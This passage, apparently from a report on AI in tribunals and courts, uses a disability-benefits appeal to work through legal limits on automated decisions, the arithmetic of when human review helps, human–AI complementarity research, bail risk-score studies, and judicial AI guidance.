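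Microsoft kept emotion detection for some accessibility tools, including its app Seeing AI. Bird gave the example of blind and low-vision users, who can benefit even from imperfect AI. If the app tells a blind man that his friend is smiling, he learns something a sighted person would have seen, and nobody loses a benefit because of it. She thought unsuitable uses of emotion detection generally outweigh suitable ones, so the decision depended on how customers would use it as well as on whether it worked.

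The withdrawal was also limited to the Azure Face services, as Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out. For other systems that claim to infer emotions, Microsoft promised careful analysis, which the lab considered a much weaker commitment. In a post that Sixteen:Nine republished in *Microsoft's Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements*, Microsoft assigned that analysis to its fitness-for-purpose requirements and a separate process for sensitive uses.

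A function can be restricted instead of being offered to everyone or left out. Microsoft kept facial recognition but made customers apply for access and describe what they wanted it for. Another reason to leave a function out, according to Google PAIR, is that people have explicitly said they don't want the task automated or augmented. In a tribunal, appellants' wishes should count as well as judges'.

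### Decisions that the law reserves

A *reserved decision* is one that a law, a professional rule or the product's own design requires a person to make. If a law reserves a decision, a person must make it even if it does well on the four criteria. Courts and their staff have their own rules, but some of the most developed law covers lenders, employers, insurers and government agencies, such as the one that refused the roofer.

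In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" seems to let a company easily avoid the rule by having software calculate a score and a person announce the result.

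*SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 7 December 2023, closed off much of that route. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, claiming they were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

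The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

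Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on the difference between informing a decision and making one. SCHUFA's score only informed the banks, since any bank could have ignored it and lent the money. But the Court looked at what banks did with the score. It was concerned that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the scoring company wouldn't have to explain a score if it hadn't made the decision, and the bank didn't know how the score worked. A supplier's legal position can therefore depend on how heavily its customers rely on the product, regardless of what the supplier says about human control.

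The ruling doesn't give a percentage at which an official is relying too heavily on recommendations. A high rate of agreement wouldn't prove much by itself, since an official might independently reach the same answer as a good recommendation. The relevant comparison is between the official's decision and the one they would have made without the recommendation.

Regulators enforce Article 22. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, linked it to an €825 million fine for Uber. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* appears to describe the same case without naming the company. Software deactivated people's accounts on an online platform when it flagged suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and no person assessed the cases. The investigation followed complaints from 171 people, and the company could still appeal when the article appeared. The article warned other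 businesses that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to count as meaningful intervention.

The European Commission has proposed that Article 22 no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the change. A draft compromise among the member states seemed to have dropped this change by March 2026 (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

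#### The United Kingdom

The UK has already moved away from a general prohibition. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may generally make significant decisions this way if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result.

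Stricter conditions apply when a decision uses sensitive data, including health data. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision. A British agency that wanted software alone to refuse disability benefits would have to meet these conditions because it would be using medical records. A phone company that automatically refused someone a contract because of their payment history generally wouldn't have to.

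The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention in *What are the ADM safeguards?*. Involvement means that a person takes part in making the decision, and if it is meaningful, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Intervention happens afterwards, when the person affected asks for a review that could change the result. An official who uses an AI copilot is supposed to be involved in the decision. If the official merely clicks through the software's refusals and reconsiders only those that people complain about, the agency is offering intervention instead.

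The definition of "meaningful" involvement is still partly open. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify, and the ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). A statutory code of practice isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions don't count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence the result. On a literal reading, a level 6 system, which acts unless someone vetoes it in time, would pass that test even if nobody ever looked at its decisions. The ordinary test concerns involvement in the decision, so an unused chance to object shouldn't be enough to meet it.

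Agents make these decisions harder to sort because they take so many steps. In October 2026 the ICO asked organisations for evidence on how they manage agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reported that the ICO expects an agent's autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, with approval thresholds that match the risk. An agent that asks a doctor the wrong question because nobody thought to flag that step would probably not meet that expectation.

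#### The EU AI Act, California and Australia

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The article also mentions automation bias by name. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some recruitment tools and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, with a separate entry for courts. According to National Law Review, a tool can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has deferred them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

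Software can meet the design duty in Article 14 and still be used in a way that Article 22 restricts. For example, a benefits system with clear explanations and an override button might meet the design duty, but if officials never have time to press the button, the agency could still be making solely automated decisions.

California's rule on medical insurance is more specific about who decides. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide what is medically necessary. This leaves room for software to speed up approvals, a division similar to the tribunal's between on-time and late appeals. In September 2026 California also banned firing by AI alone, though the word "alone" doesn't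 by itself settle how much of the work a manager has to do.

Australia's new rule covers more kinds of software, though it doesn't reserve any decision for people. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in a program to "make or inform" a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or interests. The law firm Holding Redlich explained in *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) that the program must be substantially and directly related to the decision, and that a program can qualify if it is a key factor in a person's judgment. Many copilots would fall under such a rule even if a person diligently reviewed their output.

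### What the AI companies' own terms require

A tribunal's supplier will probably build its copilot on another company's model, which comes with that company's conditions. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 set special requirements for consumer-facing products in law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment, housing and some other fields. If a product gave consumers advice or recommendations in these fields, or helped make subjective decisions that directly affected them, a qualified professional had to review the output before it became final, and the organisation had to disclose that it used AI. The requirements didn't apply to dealings between businesses.

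OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including law, medicine, employment, credit, insurance, housing and essential government services. It also barred tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

Anthropic's policy was more specific about the reviewer's qualifications than OpenAI's rule on high-stakes decisions, which required only human review. Neither policy specified how much time the reviewer needs or what the review must include, so a nominal review might go unnoticed. The companies can also change these terms at any time, so a team should check the version in force when it signs.

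The terms are still a useful minimum, since a supplier that ignores them risks losing access to the model. But they are part of a contract between companies, and the roofer isn't a party to it. If nobody had reviewed his refusal, he would need a law or a right of appeal to get it changed.

### Sorting the tribunal's decisions

The table below applies the criteria to the tribunal's inventory, with separate rows for the date and the format of the hearing. The last column marks the rows where two careful teams could reach different results. A real tribunal would also have to apply its own country's law.

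| Decision | Result | Reason | Could careful teams differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words go into the transcript | Automate with human review | Every hearing needs one, and the clerk can replay the recording | No |
| What the file summary includes | Human-led with AI support | The judge can't see what is missing without opening the file | Yes |
| When to hold the hearing | Automate with human review | People notice a bad date and can usually change it | No |
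| Whether to hold it in person or by telephone | Human-led with AI support | Software can collect the appellant's needs, but a fair format depends on the person | No |
| Which rules and past rulings apply | Human-led with AI support | Software searches faster, and the judge can read what it finds and search again | No |
| Whether to ask for more medical evidence | Human-led with AI support | Software can flag an old scan, but somebody has to weigh a new one against the delay | Yes |
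| Whether to believe the appellant | Fully human-led; build no credibility score | Nobody could check the score | No |
| Whether he is entitled | Fully human-led | An error is grave, judges differ on the facts, and he wants to persuade a person | Yes |
| What reasons to give | Human-led with AI support | Software can check citations, but only the judge knows why she decided | Yes |

Of the "no" answers, the one about the transcript is the least comfortable. A missing "not" could make the roofer lose his appeal. Replaying the recording takes as long as the hearing did, so the clerk will probably check only parts of the transcript. The tribunal should make sure those parts include everything the roofer said about walking.

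When sorting the file summary, careful teams would probably disagree about how judges work now. One team assumes that judges read all 300 pages, so a summary could tempt them to read less. Another has watched judges skim a file in twenty minutes before a hearing and thinks software would find more than they do, so it could reasonably choose "automate with human review". Counting what judges overlook without the tool would show which team is right.

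The disagreement about medical evidence is easier to resolve. One team might want software to request a new scan whenever the latest one is more than two years old, since the rule is simple and a request does little harm. Another team might object that the roofer has no income while he waits for the scan. Both could accept software that requests the scan but doesn't change the hearing date, so that the judge decides whether to delay the hearing for it.

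Entitlement is much harder, and there are two disagreements about it. The first is whether software may recommend a result. A team that favours recommendations would argue that the judge can reject them, and that comparing them with her own conclusions may help her catch a mistake. A team that opposes them would answer that the banks could have rejected SCHUFA's scores too. The tribunal can test whether recommendations make the judge more or less accurate, but the roofer wouldn't learn from that test whether he had persuaded anyone.

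The other disagreement is about whether software should decide clear cases. Suppose the agency's own doctor has written that an appellant can't walk 50 metres on most days. Software could award the benefit immediately and send everyone else to a judge, as California's insurance rule allows for approvals. The appellant would get his money months earlier, and it's hard to see what he'd lose by missing the hearing. But the agency would lose its chance to argue that the doctor was wrong, and taxpayers would pay for mistaken awards.

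Automatic awards also disadvantage the appellants who remain. A judge who knows that software has already awarded the clear cases can infer that it didn't classify the roofer's case as clear. That counts slightly against him, even if his file contains no score or recommendation. A team that wants automatic awards would have to hide that information from the judge, perhaps by sending her some of the clear cases too, but then a few people with obvious claims would wait longer for their money.

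One team might let software turn the judge's notes into a full ruling with reasons, because clear prose helps the roofer understand why he lost. Another might let it check only citations and spelling, because software that writes a fluent draft can add a reason the judge never considered but is happy to sign. If she wrote only "refuse, not convinced" in her notes, almost everything in the draft will come from the software.

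## When human review improves a decision and when it makes it worse

Human review of automated decisions improves accuracy only if the reviewer removes more errors than she adds. A clerk who can correct the software's mistakes can also change its correct answers, and when the software is usually right, she has far more chances to add an error than to remove one. For a yes-or-no task, simple arithmetic shows which effect is larger.

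### The condition for a yes-or-no task

Suppose the tribunal's software checks whether filings arrived on time, and a clerk reviews every answer. Three rates determine how many errors remain:

- e is the AI's error rate.
- c is the *catch rate*, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- f is the *false override rate*, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

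After the review, the errors are the ones the clerk missed, e(1 − c), plus the ones she introduced, (1 − e)f. Review helps only if the total is smaller than e:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f < e

This rearranges to:

c/f > (1 − e)/e

Whether human review reduces errors depends partly on how many outputs the software gets right for each one it gets wrong. If it gets fifteen filings right for each wrong one, the clerk must be more than fifteen times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one for review to reduce errors.

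The table shows 1,000 filings with an error rate of 6% and a clerk who catches 40% of the errors.

| | No review | Review, f = 2% | Review, f = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software errors that remain | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| New errors by the clerk | 0 | 18.8 | 37.6 |
| Total | 60 | about 55 | about 74 |

Here c/f must exceed 940/60, or about 15.7. It is 20 in the middle column and 10 in the last. The clerk corrects 24 mistakes in both cases, so a manager who counted only corrections would think the two reviews were equally useful.

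At an error rate of 1%, the ratio has to exceed 99. A clerk who catches 40% of the errors then improves the results only if they wrongly change fewer than 4 of the 990 correct answers. The clerk in the middle column, who reduced errors when the software was 94% accurate, would now raise them from 10 to about 26, even though she works the same way as before the software update.

Asking a reviewer to be more sceptical may not help, because she will change more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Automation bias has the opposite effect and probably leads her to change fewer of both. A reviewer who changes answers at random changes the same share of right and wrong answers, so she reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than half the time. The useful skill is telling right answers from wrong ones, and some interface changes can increase the share of wrong answers she catches.

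Choosing which filings the clerk reviews also helps. Suppose the software flags 100 of the 1,000 filings as late and is wrong about 30 of them. It accepts the other 900, including 30 that were late. To reduce errors, the clerk needs a ratio above about 2.3 for the flagged filings and 29 for the accepted ones. The clerk in the last column, with a ratio of 10, adds errors if she reviews everything, but if she reviews only the flagged filings, total errors fall from 60 to about 51. The tribunal already had a reason to check only the filings flagged as late, because those are the ones that can deprive the roofer of a hearing.

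The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the software's mistakes mostly reject good appeals, the clerk's mistakes mostly let late ones through, and the tribunal considers rejecting a good appeal five times as harmful as accepting a late one. The required ratio at 6% then falls from 15.7 to about 3.1. The formula also assumes there are only two possible answers, so changing a wrong one always makes it right. A clerk picking a hearing date could notice that the software's date is wrong and replace it with another wrong date.

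### People alone, AI alone and both together

The condition compares reviewed output with the AI's own output. A team also needs to know how well people do without the AI. If the clerk makes mistakes in 5% of filings when she works alone and 5.5% when she reviews the software's work, the combination is less accurate than she is alone, even though her review improved on the software. *Complementarity* means that a person working with AI does better than either does alone.

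*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that shows how much depends on the person. The researchers kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
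| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In both tasks the AI was wrong 27 times in 100, so human review could reduce errors only if people corrected its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones. In the bird task, people made 17 fewer errors per 100 than the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27. In the hotel review task, they made 4 more errors than the AI. They were barely better than chance on their own, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are weak at a task are also weak at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel group was still 14 points more accurate with the AI than alone, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a large improvement even though human review made the AI's answers worse.

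The 2024 paper was a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes (measured differences between two ways of doing a task). On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments came before frontier language models and often used simple classifiers.

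The same three researchers have since built a replacement that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for experiments, screen them, extract the numbers and update the pooled results as new papers appear. The October 2026 release contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, based on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments).

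Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, with a correction for small samples. Dividing by the spread allows results in different units, such as exam marks and minutes, to be combined. If people working alone average 70 on a test and the standard deviation is 10, a g of 0.53 means people with AI average about 75. A g of −0.35 means they score about 3.5 points below whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. The 2024 values, mostly from older kinds of AI, were 0.64 and −0.23, so the same pattern also appears with generative AI, in a set of studies that has almost no overlap with the earlier set.

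Results varied widely around these averages. About 93% of the variation among the effect sizes comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance (a share called I²). A tribunal therefore can't assume that its judges, when using software, will fall short of the better of judge or software working alone by the average of −0.35. When Vaccaro and colleagues dropped eight outlying experiments from the 54, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. The gain over people alone may also be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

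Of 451 experiments that compared people with and without AI, only 54 also measured how the AI did alone. In the rest, nobody can tell whether human involvement improved the AI's answers. The comparison with people alone is still useful where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024. If a law reserves the roofer's case for a judge, the tribunal mainly needs to know whether the judge decides better with the tool than without it.

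#### What seems to make a difference

The strongest predictor of whether AI helped people was who was better at the task alone. People gained a lot from the AI when it was better than they were, but not when they were better. This is less encouraging than the 2024 result, in which the pair outperformed either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46) but performed well below the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

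Dividing the work also seemed to help. In AutoAnalysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different sub-tasks had better results against both baselines. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned sub-tasks in advance, too few to show much. The AutoAnalysis result gives some support to sorting a tribunal's work row by row, so that software finds the precedents and the judge weighs them, instead of having each produce a complete ruling and the judge choose between them.

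The 2024 results also varied by type of task. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better when creating content (g = 0.19), although that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results don't establish that a tribunal should use software to help write its reasons but not to decide the outcome. The experiments measured the quality of the product, not whether the reasons were the judge's own.

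AI explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 data, but in the newer data they are associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as ideas to test in future experiments, because they tested each factor separately and the factors overlap. For example, experiments with explanations may also have recruited more skilled people.

It's also unclear how well the results apply to the newest models. The search terms included GPT, Claude and several image generators, but the paper doesn't list the models that participants used. The models it does name, such as GPT-6 Astra, did the literature review. Since the experiments had to pass peer review first, many of them probably used models that had been superseded by October 2026. The automated review can also make mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each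 stage, which they regard as a sanity check.

### When the person and the AI know the same things

One reason a person with good advice can do worse than the adviser may be that they treat the advice as new evidence even when it repeats what they already know.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much new evidence can matter. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the same patient for independent reasons, the chance is 83%.

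Now suppose the AI looked at the same X-ray as the doctor and read it the way she did. Its flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%, but if she treats the flag as an independent second opinion, she will be 83% sure. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect.

The effect of AI assistance on a person's decisions can be divided into two parts. The marginal value of the AI's information is how much she would gain if she used it perfectly, and the behavioural penalty is how much she loses by using it imperfectly. Assistance makes her decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the value.

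Both parts depend on the overlap, λ, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If a recommendation draws on 30 pieces of evidence and the person knows 20 of them, λ is two thirds.

In the model, someone estimates a number, such as how far the roofer can walk on a typical day, and the loss is the square of the error. Precision measures how closely an estimate tends to match the truth. The person's estimate has precision τH, the AI's has τA, and what everyone knew beforehand has τ0. The expected losses are:

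- Person alone: 1/(τ0 + τH)
- AI alone: 1/(τ0 + τA)
- Person with AI who ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The 1/T in the last line is the loss she would have if the AI's information were independent of hers. The other term is the additional loss from the overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. The next table uses λ = 2/3 and τ0 = τH = 1.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Smallest loss |
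|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.667 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 | Person with AI |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 | AI alone |

A weak AI makes a person's decisions slightly worse, an AI as good as she is improves them, and a better one should work without her. With this much overlap, pairing them is best only while the AI's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11, a narrow range for a technology that improves every few months.

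The range depends on λ, the share of the AI's information that is redundant. If λ is below 0.5, even a weak AI helps the person, although a strong enough AI still does better alone. If λ is above 0.75 (with τ0 and τH equal, as here), the pair is never the best choice. The tribunal would then do better with the judge alone until the AI outperforms her, and with the AI alone after that.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone will eventually make better decisions than people using AI. This conclusion depends on people double counting information they share with the AI. In the same model, a person who correctly allowed for the overlap would never do worse with the AI, and the AI alone would never do better than the two together. So the model also supports training people to avoid double counting, or building tools that supply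 what they don't already know.

The overlap probably differs between the tribunal's tools. Software that recommends a result from the roofer's file uses the same 300 pages the judge has read, and she has also heard him speak, so its agreement with her is weaker evidence than she may think. A search tool that finds a ruling she has never seen overlaps much less with what she already knows. But nobody has measured λ for tools like these, and the model assumes that the judge knows exactly how precise the software is and makes no mistake except double counting.

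#### Making the same mistakes

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines shared mistakes instead of shared information. Its key quantity is error correlation, which is high when the person and the AI tend to be wrong about the same cases.

Suppose an AI and the person reviewing its work are each right 80% of the time. The AI gets 20 cases in 100 wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, she would have got 16 of those 20 right by herself, so she has a good chance of correcting them. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, she would have got only about 3 right. Even careful review adds little in that case, because she would have made most of the same mistakes.

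Guo and colleagues prove, under their model's assumptions, that when the correlation between two partners' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule that combines their answers using each one's stated confidence can beat the better partner. They tested this on people and AI models labelling pictures. In 2,153 pairs below the threshold, combining the answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2%. In 1,847 pairs above it, the gain was 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger when one partner was much better than the other at knowing when it was likely to be wrong.

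The exact threshold is less reliable than the general pattern. The paper's plain-English explanation gives a correlation threshold of about 0.8 for two partners who are each right 80% of the time. But for equally accurate partners, the published formula reduces to a²/(1 − a), where a is their accuracy. At 80% that equals 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula is meant for accuracies close to 50%, so a tribunal shouldn't use it to set a limit for software that is right 94% of the time.

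The proof also covers only a mechanical combination of two answers. A judge who reads the software's reasoning might think of a third answer, or see that both had relied on the same outdated scan. Guo and colleagues exclude that kind of deliberation from their result. Many people hope a judge will deliberate this way with a copilot, and the bound can't show that they are wrong.

### Judges who see risk scores

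Some of the best evidence about real judges comes from bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until trial. Software predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. If the defendant goes free, later records show whether he missed a court date or was arrested again.

Nobody learns whether the people a judge detains would have come back to court if released. Researchers call this difficulty the selective labels problem, and the two main studies deal with it in different ways.

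#### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County. This tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The researchers calculated scores and a recommendation for all 1,891 cases, and randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw them.

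| Judge's decision | Judge didn't see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

A high agreement rate proves little by itself. In the left-hand column, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 69.9% of the cases in which she never saw them, so seeing them raised the agreement rate by only about 5.6 points.

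Random selection also gets around part of the selective labels problem, because the two groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would have behaved well with a signature bond. If the groups are the same size and the judge gave signature bonds to ten more of these people in one group than in the other, she must have demanded cash from about ten fewer of them in that group. The researchers can therefore compare the errors in the two groups without knowing the total number of errors in either.

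The tool's recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, whether or not she had seen its advice, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble. In cases where she didn't see its advice, the tool recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, and she required it 25.2% of the time. A large language model tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse.

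This was an interim analysis of one county, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) consider the trial large enough to rule out a transformative effect.

#### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges in a large American city made good decisions when they overrode risk scores. The judges had used the scores for years and often overrode them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges.

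A lenient judge releases more people, so more of them will get into trouble even if she ranks their risks perfectly. To avoid confusing leniency with poor judgment, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated the outcomes if the city had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, lenient judges had released many people similar to those strict judges detained, which gave some indication of how the detained people would have behaved.

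The overrides increased misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the 62 judges did worse than it, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random.

Stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates wouldn't have shown which judges were helping. The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and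 money, and the weaker judges to race.

The stronger judges had about as many years of experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A general policy on overrides is difficult because a ban would remove the help of the best judges, while trusting all judges' discretion would keep the mistakes of the rest.

#### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The judge in Wisconsin did better than the tool, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. The two studies involved different tools and judges, but they also measured performance differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted each unnecessary demand for cash bail as an error, so a harsh tool scored badly. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so harshness didn't count against the algorithm. A tool can rank people well by risk and still recommend bail too often,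 so a court that bought one would have to decide which measure fits its purpose.

Neither study found that judges accepted whatever the software recommended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of over-reliance in this research generally, and cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the recommendations' influence declined over time. But a bail judge who gets a score from 1 to 6 still has to make the decision herself, while a copilot that supplies a finished ruling gives her much more to accept.

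A recommendation can also change decisions without making them more accurate. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright thinks recommendations may change how much blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a judge releases someone on the software's advice and he commits a crime, she can point to the recommendation. This could influence her decision even if she learned nothing about him from the advice.

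### When there is no right answer to check

Bail decisions suit this kind of research unusually well. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so researchers can fairly compare their predictions with the software's. A judge passing sentence may also consider punishment and deterrence, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may have had another purpose. Even in bail cases, the records show arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police are looking.

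Other legal questions are further from having an answer that researchers can check. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples are whether a legal opinion is correct and how much a court should award in damages. The tribunal can measure e for filing dates, because a date is either inside or outside the limit, but it can't measure e in the same way for the roofer's entitlement if that depends on whether to believe him.

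Comparing the software with one judge might not show the tribunal much, because judges can disagree with each other. Suppose two judges read the same 100 files and disagree about 15 of them. If the software disagrees with the first judge about 12, it would be odd to call that a 12% error rate, since by the same measure the second judge's would be 15%. A panel of three judges would provide a steadier standard, but the software would be marked wrong whenever it was right and the panel was wrong. It would also look more accurate than it was if it shared the panel's mistakes.

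Even where the tribunal can measure accuracy, the result doesn't settle who should decide. Suppose everyone accepted the panel's answers as correct, and the software alone matched them more often than a judge using it did. If correct awards were all that mattered, that would be a strong argument for letting the software decide. But the tribunal also promised the roofer a hearing before somebody he could persuade, and these error rates don't measure whether he got one.

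Accuracy is also an unreliable reason to keep the judge. If she stays because she catches more mistakes than she makes, a better model could remove that reason, as in the clerk's case, when the error rate fell from 6% to 1%. Anyone who believes the roofer is owed a human decision needs a reason that would still apply if the software never made a mistake.

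## Where courts have drawn the line

Judges in England and Wales, India, the United States and Canada have written rules or guidance on their own use of AI, and all of them leave the ruling to a human judge. They disagree much more about using AI for the work before the ruling, particularly summarising evidence and drafting judgments. In the roofer's appeal, an AI summary could leave out how rarely he can walk 50 metres, or an AI draft could include a reason the judge never had.

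### The rules task by task

The newest rules for England and Wales are in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued on 9 October 2026. Under the statement, AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case", as quoted by Legal Cheek, or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. Nor may they displace a judge's assessment of evidence, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, as Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*.

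That statement mainly guides the senior judges and officials who choose and test the tools. For everyday use, judges have the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which lists tasks for which AI is useful and tasks for which it isn't recommended.

The High Court of Gujarat, in western India, is stricter. Its April 2026 policy, which also covers the district courts below it, bars the use of AI in judicial reasoning, evaluating evidence, bail, sentencing, and drafting orders and judgments, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*. Scroll.in reported that the ban applies even when a judge reviews the output. Anyone who breaks the policy commits misconduct.

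The US federal judiciary has left most of the detail on AI use to individual courts. Its interim guidance went to all federal judges and staff on 31 July 2025. The guidance hasn't been published, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends independent verification of all AI output and extreme caution with new legal questions. It also encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use AI.

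Practice varies a lot as a result. In a survey of federal judges, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) found that one in three permitted AI in their chambers and one in four had no official policy. Judge Sidney Thomas, who heads the courts' AI task force, told Reuters that more guidance may arrive within the next year, as reported in InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026).

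American judges can find a list of tasks in the unofficial guidelines that five judges and a professor published in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025). The table compares these guidelines with the rules in England and Wales and in Gujarat.

| Task | England and Wales | Gujarat | Dixon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Judges have piloted it | Allowed, but someone must verify it | Allowed for unofficial or preliminary versions |
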